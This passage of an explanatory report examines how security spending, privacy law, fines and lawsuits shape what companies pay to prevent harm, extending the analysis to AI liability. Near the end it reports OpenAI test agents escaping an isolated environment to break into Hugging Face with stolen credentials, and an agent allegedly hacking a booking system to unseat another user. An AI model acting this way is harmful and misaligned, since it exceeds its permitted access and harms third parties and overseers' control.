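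It is hard to separate cause from effect in studies of individual organisations, because organisations that expect attacks tend to spend more on security. One study that Hydari and colleagues cite found that security investment reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones. The study attributes the increase to skilled attackers taking heavy security spending as a sign that there is something worth stealing. If so, the Gordon–Loeb model's assumption that attackers don't respond to spending fails for the organisations with the most to lose.

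All this spending did not prevent a rise in cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate, and many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI.

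The British agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Equifax and Change Healthcare had also skipped inexpensive precautions. A company can buy many security products and still fail to install fixes. AI shortens the time it has to install them, so slow routine work costs more than it used to.

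### What this means for AI

The history of cybersecurity suggests that companies will first pay to prevent AI failures that stop their own business. An AI agent that deletes a retailer's order database would disrupt the retailer in roughly the same way as ransomware. A chatbot that gives thousands of shoppers slightly wrong advice is more like card theft, because each loss is small and few victims will trace it to its source. The bad advice could easily do more harm in total, and companies could still spend less on preventing it.

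Card companies could make shops protect other people's money because the shops needed to accept card payments. Large business customers could put similar pressure on AI suppliers by refusing to buy from those that can't show test results. If Kesari's finding about data breaches also applies to AI, requiring companies to report incidents to a regulator may help more than requiring them to tell only the people affected.

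In the 2026 IANS survey, 69% of security chiefs named AI as a focus for new spending. This includes using AI to automate their own security work, which protects the company but doesn't necessarily make its AI safer for other people. Security teams have good reason to check whether an agent could leak the company's secrets, but it may be no one's job to check whether the agent could harm people outside the company.

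## What did privacy law do to company budgets and behaviour?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, applies to any company that sells to people in the EU or tracks what they do there. Companies that monitor people on a large scale, or handle large amounts of sensitive data such as health records, must appoint a data protection officer, which makes protecting people outside the company someone's job. Companies must also assess the risks in writing before they use personal data in a way that could seriously affect people's rights.

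For serious breaches, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Britain's earlier law, the maximum was £500,000. Facebook paid that maximum, equal to less than ten minutes of its 2017 revenue, over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

### The rush before the deadline

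The main record of privacy budgets comes from a trade body, the International Association of Privacy Professionals. IAPP (2018) surveyed 550 in-house privacy professionals, 43% of them in the United States and 37% in the EU. Their organisations spent an average of about $3 million on GDPR compliance, and 56% said they were still not compliant. Outside lawyers and consultants accounted for a third of that spending, the same share as staff, according to MediaPost's *Over Half Of Firms Still Not Compliant With GDPR*.

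After the deadline, the average privacy budget fell by half. The largest organisations cut their annual spending from as much as $6 million or $7 million to between $1 million and $2 million. The average team kept growing, from 6.8 full-time staff to 10, but the median stayed at two, so a few big employers did most of the hiring.

The later figures in this table come from IAPP (2021), which had 473 responses, and IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), which had more than 670 from 45 countries and territories.

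| Year | Mean privacy budget | Median privacy budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | – |
| 2018 | $1.0 million | – |
| 2019 | $622,000 | $200,000 |
| 2020 | $676,000 | $300,000 |
| 2021 | $873,000 | $350,000 |
| 2022 | $1.80 million | $375,000 |
| 2023 | $1.60 million | $375,000 |
| 2024 | $1.75 million | $375,000 |

IAPP recruits respondents from its members and newsletter readers, so the surveys miss most companies where nobody works on privacy. The flat median since 2022 may also be misleading. Respondents probably picked a range, such as $250,000 to $500,000, and IAPP used the midpoint. If so, the typical budget could have grown a good deal within a range without changing the reported median.

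Privacy budgets rise much more slowly than company size. In 2024 the median was $50,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and around $2 million at those with more than 80,000. That is at least $500 per employee at the small organisations and less than $30 at the large ones. Organisations also spend much less on privacy than on security. The average privacy budget was $2.4 million at organisations with revenue of $9 billion to $19.9 billion, whereas security budgets in the IANS survey were above $30 million at companies with revenue of more than $10 billion. The two surveys cover different years and the IANS survey includes some much bigger companies, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it.

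More recent surveys conflict on whether privacy budgets are growing. Cisco (2026), a maker of networking and security products, surveyed over 5,200 technology and security staff with privacy duties in September 2025. Of their organisations, 38% had spent at least $5 million on privacy in the past year, up from 14% in the previous edition. That same month ISACA, an association for IT auditors and other technology professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 people who work on privacy, and half expected their budgets to shrink. The median privacy team had already shrunk from eight people to five, according to IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard*. But 75% of the decision-makers in Forrester's *Five Privacy Trends To Consider For Data Privacy Day 2026* (2026) expected budgets to grow.

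The jump Cisco reported is hard to believe. Only 43% of its respondents said privacy spending had risen, so more than half of the organisations whose spending rose would have had to move above the $5 million threshold within a single year. Cisco also nearly doubled its sample, and its respondents may count security and data-management tools that a privacy officer would leave out.

Cisco also reports that 99% of organisations saw measurable benefits from their privacy spending. But at most 24% valued those benefits at $5 million or more, even counting everyone who was unsure. At least 14% must therefore have spent more on privacy than they thought they got back.

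### Fines against the maximum

Even the largest privacy fines in the EU have been well below 4% of turnover. The table's shares for the first three fines are estimates based on each company's revenue in the year before the fine.

| Company and regulator | Fine | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Google, France, 2019 | €50 million | about 1% |
| Amazon, Luxembourg, 2021 | €746 million | about 6% |
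| Meta, Ireland, 2023 | €1.2 billion | about 27% |
| Meta, Italy, 2026 | €805 million | 12% |

The Italian fine concerned a feature that looked through photos on people's Android phones and suggested ones to post on Facebook. The fine was about 0.47% of Meta's worldwide turnover, or less than two days' revenue. The regulator started at €700 million and raised the fine to €805 million, partly for poor cooperation (Rijo, 2026, *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows*). Meta can settle for half that amount if it obeys the regulator's orders and pays before the appeal deadline, which gives it a reason to fix the feature quickly instead of spending years in court.

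(Strictly speaking, this was not a GDPR fine. As Panetta notes in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*, it rests on separate EU privacy rules. Italy's version requires consent to access information on a phone, whether or not any damage results, according to Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026).)

Fines alone can't explain the rush to comply in 2018. A company with $1 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of $40 million. If it expected to be fined a tenth of that, or $4 million, when caught, spending $3 million on compliance would pay for itself only by cutting the chance of a fine by 75 percentage points. The actual chance is usually tiny. EU privacy regulators issued 335 fines in 2025, by Forrester's count, and the EU has more than 30 million businesses.

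Part of the explanation may be that companies had no record of GDPR fines to go by in 2018 and were frightened by the prospect of fines of up to 4% of turnover. Business customers also put pressure on companies. GDPR requires companies to vet any supplier that handles personal data for them, and IAPP found that demands from business partners were one of the main reasons for having a privacy programme. A quarter of respondents had changed suppliers because of GDPR, although only 7% of suppliers said they had lost business.

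Many companies also seem to comply just because the law requires it. In the 2021 survey, 62% of privacy teams said their top priority was complying with one law or another, and 2% said it was reducing the risk of lawsuits. In IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025), the most commonly cited motive for organisations to govern their technology was reputation, at 87%, though respondents may prefer to cite reputation rather than fear of a fine.

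Fines can still influence companies that never receive one. In IAPP's 2024 survey, about one in five respondents had changed their approach to privacy because of enforcement or lawsuits against someone else. A regulator that fines a few hundred companies a year may therefore affect many thousands. A calculation based only on each company's own chance of a fine would leave out this effect.

### Companies used less data

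Compliance budgets don't show what companies stop doing because of a privacy law. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records of what companies bought from a global cloud-computing provider to compare EU companies with similar American ones before and after GDPR. The records are monthly and run from 2015 to 2021, according to NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*. After GDPR, the EU companies cut the data they stored by 26% and the processing they did by 15%, relative to the American companies.

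Demirer and colleagues estimate that GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data and raised total production costs by 0.1% to 0.5%. For a company with costs of $500 million, that is $500,000 to $2.5 million a year. By comparison, the average privacy budget at companies with revenue of $101 million to $999 million was about $486,000 in 2024. The two costs may overlap, but much of what GDPR costs a company is probably not in its privacy budget.

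In the 2018 IAPP survey, 76% of organisations said GDPR had prompted them to delete data. Deleting data leaves less for a thief to steal or an employee to misuse. But the figure does not show what they deleted, and deleting old server logs matters much less to the public than deleting medical records.

GDPR may also have driven some products off the market. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that GDPR cut both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

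Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study has no control group and probably overestimates the number of apps that left because of GDPR. This objection is serious because an app in Google's store usually sells everywhere, which makes it hard to compare affected apps with unaffected ones, as Demirer and colleagues could do with European and American companies. If Google had removed low-quality apps in the same months, the data would look much the same. The loss of new apps also came with a benefit, because European apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022).

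*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that young European technology companies also attracted fewer and smaller investments after May 2018, compared with those in the United States and elsewhere. The effect was strongest for ventures that were newer, relied on data, or sold to consumers. An early release from DCI, a research group that funded two of the authors, reported that the number of monthly deals fell by 26.1% and the average amount per deal by 33.8%.

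Investment fell much more in 2018, when regulators could begin to fine companies under GDPR, than in 2016, when EU lawmakers passed it. The study covers only about a year after fines became possible, so it can't show whether investors came back once they understood the rules. A follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, suggests that some effects reached further, since American investors became less likely to lead European deals.

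### A federal order and a state's lawsuits

The United States has no general privacy law like GDPR, but companies there have still paid large sums over privacy. In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier promise to the agency about users' control of their data. The fine was about 9% of the company's revenue the year before, more than twice the maximum share GDPR allows. Facebook had already set aside $3 billion, and its share price rose on the day the news came out.

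The order that came with the fine probably did more than the fine itself. For 20 years, Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and let an outside assessor inspect its privacy programme. Its chief executive must personally certify that the company complies, and could face penalties for certifying falsely. This helps with the problem of managers who leave before the lawsuits arrive, because the chief executive takes on a personal risk when signing the certificate.

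By early 2025 the company, now called Meta, said it had over 3,000 people working mainly on privacy and had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, which is more than the fine. The changes haven't always worked. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, an accusation Meta disputed. The photo feature that Italy punished also dates from 2023, when the reviews were well under way.

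Illinois relies on private lawsuits to enforce its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, and in 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they need not prove any further harm. This removes most of the obstacles that keep victims out of court, such as having to trace a stolen identity back to a particular company.

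Facebook used to scan users' photos and suggest the names of people in them. In 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement of a lawsuit over this feature, covering about 6.9 million Illinois users. That is about $94 per user, compared with about $20 per American and Canadian user for the FTC's fine. Later in 2021, Facebook switched the feature off worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion people's face data. The lawsuit was only part of the reason. Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation, and the FTC's order had also restricted its use of face recognition.

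Other companies kept some products and features out of Illinois. Sony does not sell its face-recognising robot dog there, and Google left the state out when it launched a feature that matched selfies with paintings. Many of the companies that were sued were employers whose staff clocked in by fingerprint, and most of them could have complied with a one-page consent form.

Penalties under the law could also far exceed the harm. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation. The burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. It settled for $9.4 million, and in 2024 lawmakers limited each person to a single award. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet, could not afford a large settlement, so it offered its victims a 23% stake in the company.

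The FTC's order changed how Facebook reviews its products, while the Illinois law helped to remove one. The difference may have more to do with what the rules say than with who enforces them. Texas has a biometric law similar to Illinois's that only its attorney general can enforce, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion.

### Paperwork or protection?

Ari Waldman, a law professor, thinks much of this spending bought paperwork. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argues that privacy laws are vague enough to let companies decide what compliance means. Their lawyers and software suppliers turn a duty to protect people into policies, training courses and completed assessments. Regulators and courts then accept these documents as proof of compliance, and producing them soon becomes all the law requires in practice. In earlier interviews, Waldman found that many engineers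 thought of privacy as a matter of notices or encryption and seldom involved privacy staff in their designs.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. In America and Germany, they found officers with real influence, who had access to senior managers and colleagues inside the business units that designed products. They attribute this influence in America partly to the FTC's broad and unpredictable powers. Because nobody could write a complete checklist of what the FTC might punish, companies needed a senior person to think ahead. In countries with more detailed rules, privacy staff spent more time on formal requirements.

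These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one company can have a good privacy officer while another has a powerless one. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and those officers were describing their own work. Waldman talked to the people who were supposed to follow privacy officers' advice.

The surveys give a fair amount of support to Waldman. According to IAPP's 2024 report, about 70% of European organisations now have a data protection officer, compared with 40% of North American ones. The title may not mean much, because IAPP found that in 2018 only 27% of these officers had full-time staff of their own. In 2024, 85% of organisations relied on promises in contracts to make sure suppliers protected personal data, and only 15% carried out their own on-site audits, down from 31% in 2018. The rise of remote work may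 account for some of the fall, but relying on a contract is also much cheaper than carrying out an on-site audit.

The best evidence against him is the 26% cut in stored data, which companies could not have achieved through paperwork alone. The cut appears in the cloud provider's records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own work. GDPR seems to have produced a lot of paperwork and also some real restraint, but nobody has shown how much harm that restraint prevented. In 2024, only 21% of respondents were totally confident that their organisation complied with privacy law.

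Regulators can make paperwork less useful by testing products themselves. In the Italian case, the regulator's engineers installed Facebook on an Android phone and looked at what it did. Users had tapped "allow" to post a photo, and the regulator decided that this did not count as consent for other features to read the gallery.

### How privacy teams inherited AI

When companies started to worry about AI, their privacy teams already knew how to do much of the work, because they had learned under GDPR to keep an inventory of systems, assess new technology before launch and question suppliers. Privacy law also applied directly to AI that used personal data. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. The EU's AI Act has since introduced separate fines.

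AI governance rose from privacy teams' ninth most important priority in 2022 to their second in 2023, according to IAPP. By 2024, 69% of chief privacy officers had taken on responsibility for it. But another IAPP survey found that 22% of organisations gave the main responsibility to privacy teams, 22% to legal and compliance, and 17% to IT.

This makes spending on AI safety harder to find. If a privacy lawyer on a salary of $150,000 now works on AI two days a week, the company is spending $60,000 a year on AI governance without having created a budget for it. Counting only AI budgets would miss that money, and counting the whole privacy team would include too much. AI work also competes with privacy work for the same staff. Over half of the respondents in IAPP's 2024 survey named budget constraints as an obstacle to privacy compliance alone, before any extra work from AI.

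Privacy teams also tend to look for privacy problems and can miss other kinds. The retailer's privacy team would probably check whether its chatbot could show one customer another customer's order history. But a wrong answer about refunds need not involve personal data, so a privacy assessment could approve the chatbot without anyone testing its answers about refunds. The engineers and product staff best placed to catch that mistake are often missing from the committees that oversee AI. In Cisco's survey, only 16% of governance committees included someone from engineering and 8% someone from the product team, compared with 57% that included someone from IT.

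## What can a company lose today when its AI causes harm?

A wrong answer about refunds usually costs a company very little, even when the customer brings a claim. In February 2024, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees, over its chatbot's wrong answer. The tribunal handles small claims, so its decision doesn't bind other courts. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied. So far, the biggest bills have mostly gone to AI developers like Anthropic rather than deployers like Air Canada.

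### What a victim has to prove in the United States

The United States has no general law on liability for AI, so most victims rely on state tort law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. A victim would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or restricting its model. That is hard to show while companies are still working out what careful testing involves.

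A company can be liable even if it was as careful as its competitors. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand found tugboats unfit for sea because they had no working radios to warn them of a storm, even though the industry had not generally adopted radios. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concludes that AI developers already face considerable exposure to liability, particularly if they release models without rigorous safety procedures. It also describes how courts will apply the law as quite uncertain.

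The victim must also link the harm to a fault in the model, and often nobody can explain why a model gave a particular answer. Many legal scholars therefore favour strict liability for companies that sell AI. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), the law professor Mark Geistfeld objects that they overlook how much this would raise the cost of insuring against injury, which could hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. His view may have some influence on judges, because he leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability. Some cases, however, won't require anyone to explain the model. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

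Product liability would spare victims from proving carelessness in some cases, but it applies only to products, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. The first important ruling came in a case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son took his own life. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) lists strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices among her claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. They didn't disclose the terms, so other companies can't use the case to estimate their own expected loss.

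Negligence and product liability mainly cover injury and property damage. A business that only loses money because of a bad model generally has to rely on its contract, which may cap what it can recover. But since January 2026, a company in California can't defend itself by arguing that its AI acted on its own, which is roughly what Air Canada tried.

### Europe's new rule for defective software

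Suing over faulty software is about to become much easier in the EU. A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. The maker of a defective product is strictly liable for the harm it causes, though many countries exempt the maker from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

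Suppose one company sells an app that recommends doses of medicine, and the app runs on another company's model. A flaw in the model leads to a dose that puts a patient in hospital. The patient can claim the full loss from either company. The model developer's "as is" terms don't protect it from the patient's claim, although the two companies can still split the cost between themselves. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one once the patient shows that it is likely. The court can also order a company to hand over evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses.

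The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it wouldn't help a shopper whom a chatbot misled about a refund.

It's also unclear how far EU product liability law covers bad advice. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad answer is also just information. The victim would reply that the software is defective because it generated the answer.

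A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims do depend on fault, such as a job applicant who claims that a biased system rejected them. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claimants still have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

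The AI Act adds fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher amount is the limit for all but smaller companies. Axios notes that regulators can already fine companies for failing to disclose certain AI interactions, while the rules for high-risk systems are still to come. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A 3% fine on those nine months alone would be about $1 billion. But the largest EU privacy fines have stayed well below their maximum, and AI fines may too.

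### Bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would change who pays when AI causes harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also restrict the contract terms that developers use to limit their liability to deployers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about their models.

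Neither bill focuses on harm to strangers, where liability can add the most. A more recent discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Axios reports that a Senate bill on children's safety would require online platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that keep minors engaged, but that the House passed a bill without that duty. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

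### $1.5 billion for pirated books

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over the millions of pirated books it had downloaded. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reports that the two sides settled three months before the trial was due to start. The judge had ruled that training a model on books could be lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

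American copyright law lets courts award between $750 and $150,000 per work for deliberate copying, without proof of what the author lost. Anthropic's settlement covers about 480,000 books, so a jury could have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion. The company is paying about $3,000 per book. The court gave final approval in July 2026, and Anthropic made a $450 million payment in August, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

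When Anthropic agreed to the settlement, the amount equalled almost a third of its annualized revenue. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the same amount equalled about eight days' revenue. A fixed penalty can quickly become less of a deterrent to a company growing this fast.

The settlement also did little to make AI safer. It gives developers a strong reason to buy or license the books they train on, but a model trained on legally purchased books is just as likely to give dangerous advice.

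### Families and states against OpenAI

The lawsuits most relevant to safety concern what chatbots tell their users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and that OpenAI had designed it defectively and failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI denied responsibility. In September, Insurance Journal reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had met OpenAI's chief executive and thought the company was working urgently on changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls that month.

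This is some of the best evidence that liability can make an AI developer more careful, since the change came within weeks, long before any judgment. But OpenAI was under other pressure too. The case was in the news around the world, and OpenAI had good reason to satisfy Bonta, who was also reviewing its plan to restructure as a more conventional company.

The lawsuits continued after the changes. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

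No jury has yet awarded damages for one of these deaths. The $243 million verdict against Tesla came from a single crash, and a dozen awards of that size would total $2.9 billion. The families will find it harder to prove causation than crash victims do, because OpenAI can argue that someone who was already in distress might have died anyway. OpenAI has also argued that Raine broke its terms of use.

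### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing services.

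Ordinary damages for the harm would probably be modest. But California sued OpenAI in November, and that suit could cost the company much more. The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities under its unfair-competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

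The size of the penalty will depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted once, 80 of them would cost the two defendants a total of $400,000. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and a court could count every misleading message separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty calculated that way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

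California also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a claim that lets a judge order a company to change how it operates. An order that slowed OpenAI's testing of new models could easily cost the company more than the penalties. Equifax's settlement similarly required the company to spend $1 billion on security.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". Negligence law generally makes companies liable only for harms they could have foreseen. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests that the major labs all knew about the danger. Any developer whose agents escape from a test in future will find it harder to argue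 that it could not have foreseen the harm.

The lawsuit also gives developers a reason to be open about their incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also accuses the company of withholding details from investigators. By contrast, General Motors employees learned to avoid words like "defect" because juries might see them. If courts accept California's argument, an AI company that keeps quiet about its failures could be sued for deception as well as for the failures themselves.

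Other authorities may also take action. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the break-in. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

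The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and then seek heavy penalties if the company violates that order, as the agency did with Facebook. It has also made companies delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. Losing a model that cost billions of dollars to train would hurt a developer far more than most fines.

### What Anthropic told its investors

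When Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it had to disclose its risks to investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the copyright settlement. The company also disclosed that insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits was getting more expensive.

Anthropic has given some indemnities without a cap, including one for intellectual-property claims. If an author sued 1,000 customers over the same passage, and each case cost $500,000 to defend and settle, Anthropic would owe $500 million. For most other failures, a customer could recover at most a year's fees. Developers therefore bear much more of the cost when their models infringe copyright than when they mislead or endanger people.

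The worst losses could exceed any available insurance. Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Anthropic has about $131 billion of its own money by Mowshowitz's account, which is 87 times the copyright settlement, but it has promised to spend far more than that on computing.

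These warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks each loss is. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have a strong incentive to list as many as they can. Anthropic's list is 69,800 words long and includes the risk that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business-school dean, complains that the filing treats harms only as costs to Anthropic, and wants the company to publish a second document on the harm to everyone else. The filing's focus is unsurprising, since investors have a right to know what they could lose. But a board that read only the filing would learn about harm to other people mainly in cases where Anthropic might have to pay for it.

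Anthropic also told investors that it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes. Those losses would come within months, while a lawsuit over a rushed release might take years.

### What deployers have paid

Most deployers pay much less. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle claims that its recruitment software automatically rejected older applicants. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of a A$440,000 fee after Australian officials learned that a report it had written for them with the help of AI contained invented references.

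The biggest threat to companies that use AI in hiring may come from a lawsuit against a supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, and he sued Workday in 2023. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that employers had handed part of the hiring decision to Workday, which made it their agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim, but she did not decide whether the software discriminated.

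Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered by the claim. Nobody knows how many applicants could prove a loss, but if 100,000 of them won an average of $1,000, Workday would owe $100 million. The ruling also puts pressure on Workday, which can test its software for bias once on behalf of thousands of employers, most of which couldn't test it as well themselves. The employers are still liable for their own hiring decisions.

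Patients have also sued American health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly denied them care their doctors had recommended. In 2025, a judge allowed patients suing UnitedHealth to pursue claims that the insurer had broken its contract with them. These patients are in a better position than most victims of AI because they know what they lost and which company refused to pay.

AI agents make responsibility harder to assign. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The person who lost the place might blame the user, the company that supplied the agent or the developer of its model, but would probably not sue any of them over a fitness class.

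### 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

In September 2026 the research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Celine Robinson and Sasha Romanosky, who had earlier studied the cost of cyber incidents. They looked at one public database of incidents involving generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, and another of lawsuits. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, gives the main figures:

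| Database | Total | Largest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 713 | 599 involving misinformation or deepfakes | 84% |
| Lawsuits | 249 | 150 over intellectual property or how developers trained their models | 60% |

Most of the recorded harm involves deepfakes, while most of the lawsuits are about copyright. Someone who appears in a fake video may never find out who made it, but a publisher knows which developers to sue and has the money to do it. Companies that only use AI rarely appear in the data, according to Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

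This could persuade deployers that they have little to fear. The retailer in the earlier example bought a NZ$15,000 testing programme only because it estimated a 2% annual chance of a NZ$600,000 penalty. If it looked through these lawsuits, found no companies like itself and lowered its estimate to 0.2%, testing would save it only NZ$9,900 a year. It would cancel the programme, even though its chatbot would still give the same wrong answers.

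The figures can't establish whether deployers are causing little harm. The databases contain only what becomes public, and Hinton notes that many incidents remain unconfirmed. RAND's figures cover only generative AI, so they probably leave out much of the older software that scores job applicants and patients. Other counts are higher. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reports more than 700 AI lawsuits in the United States from 2020 to 2025, and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. That growth started from very few cases, and brokers benefit when companies worry about being sued.

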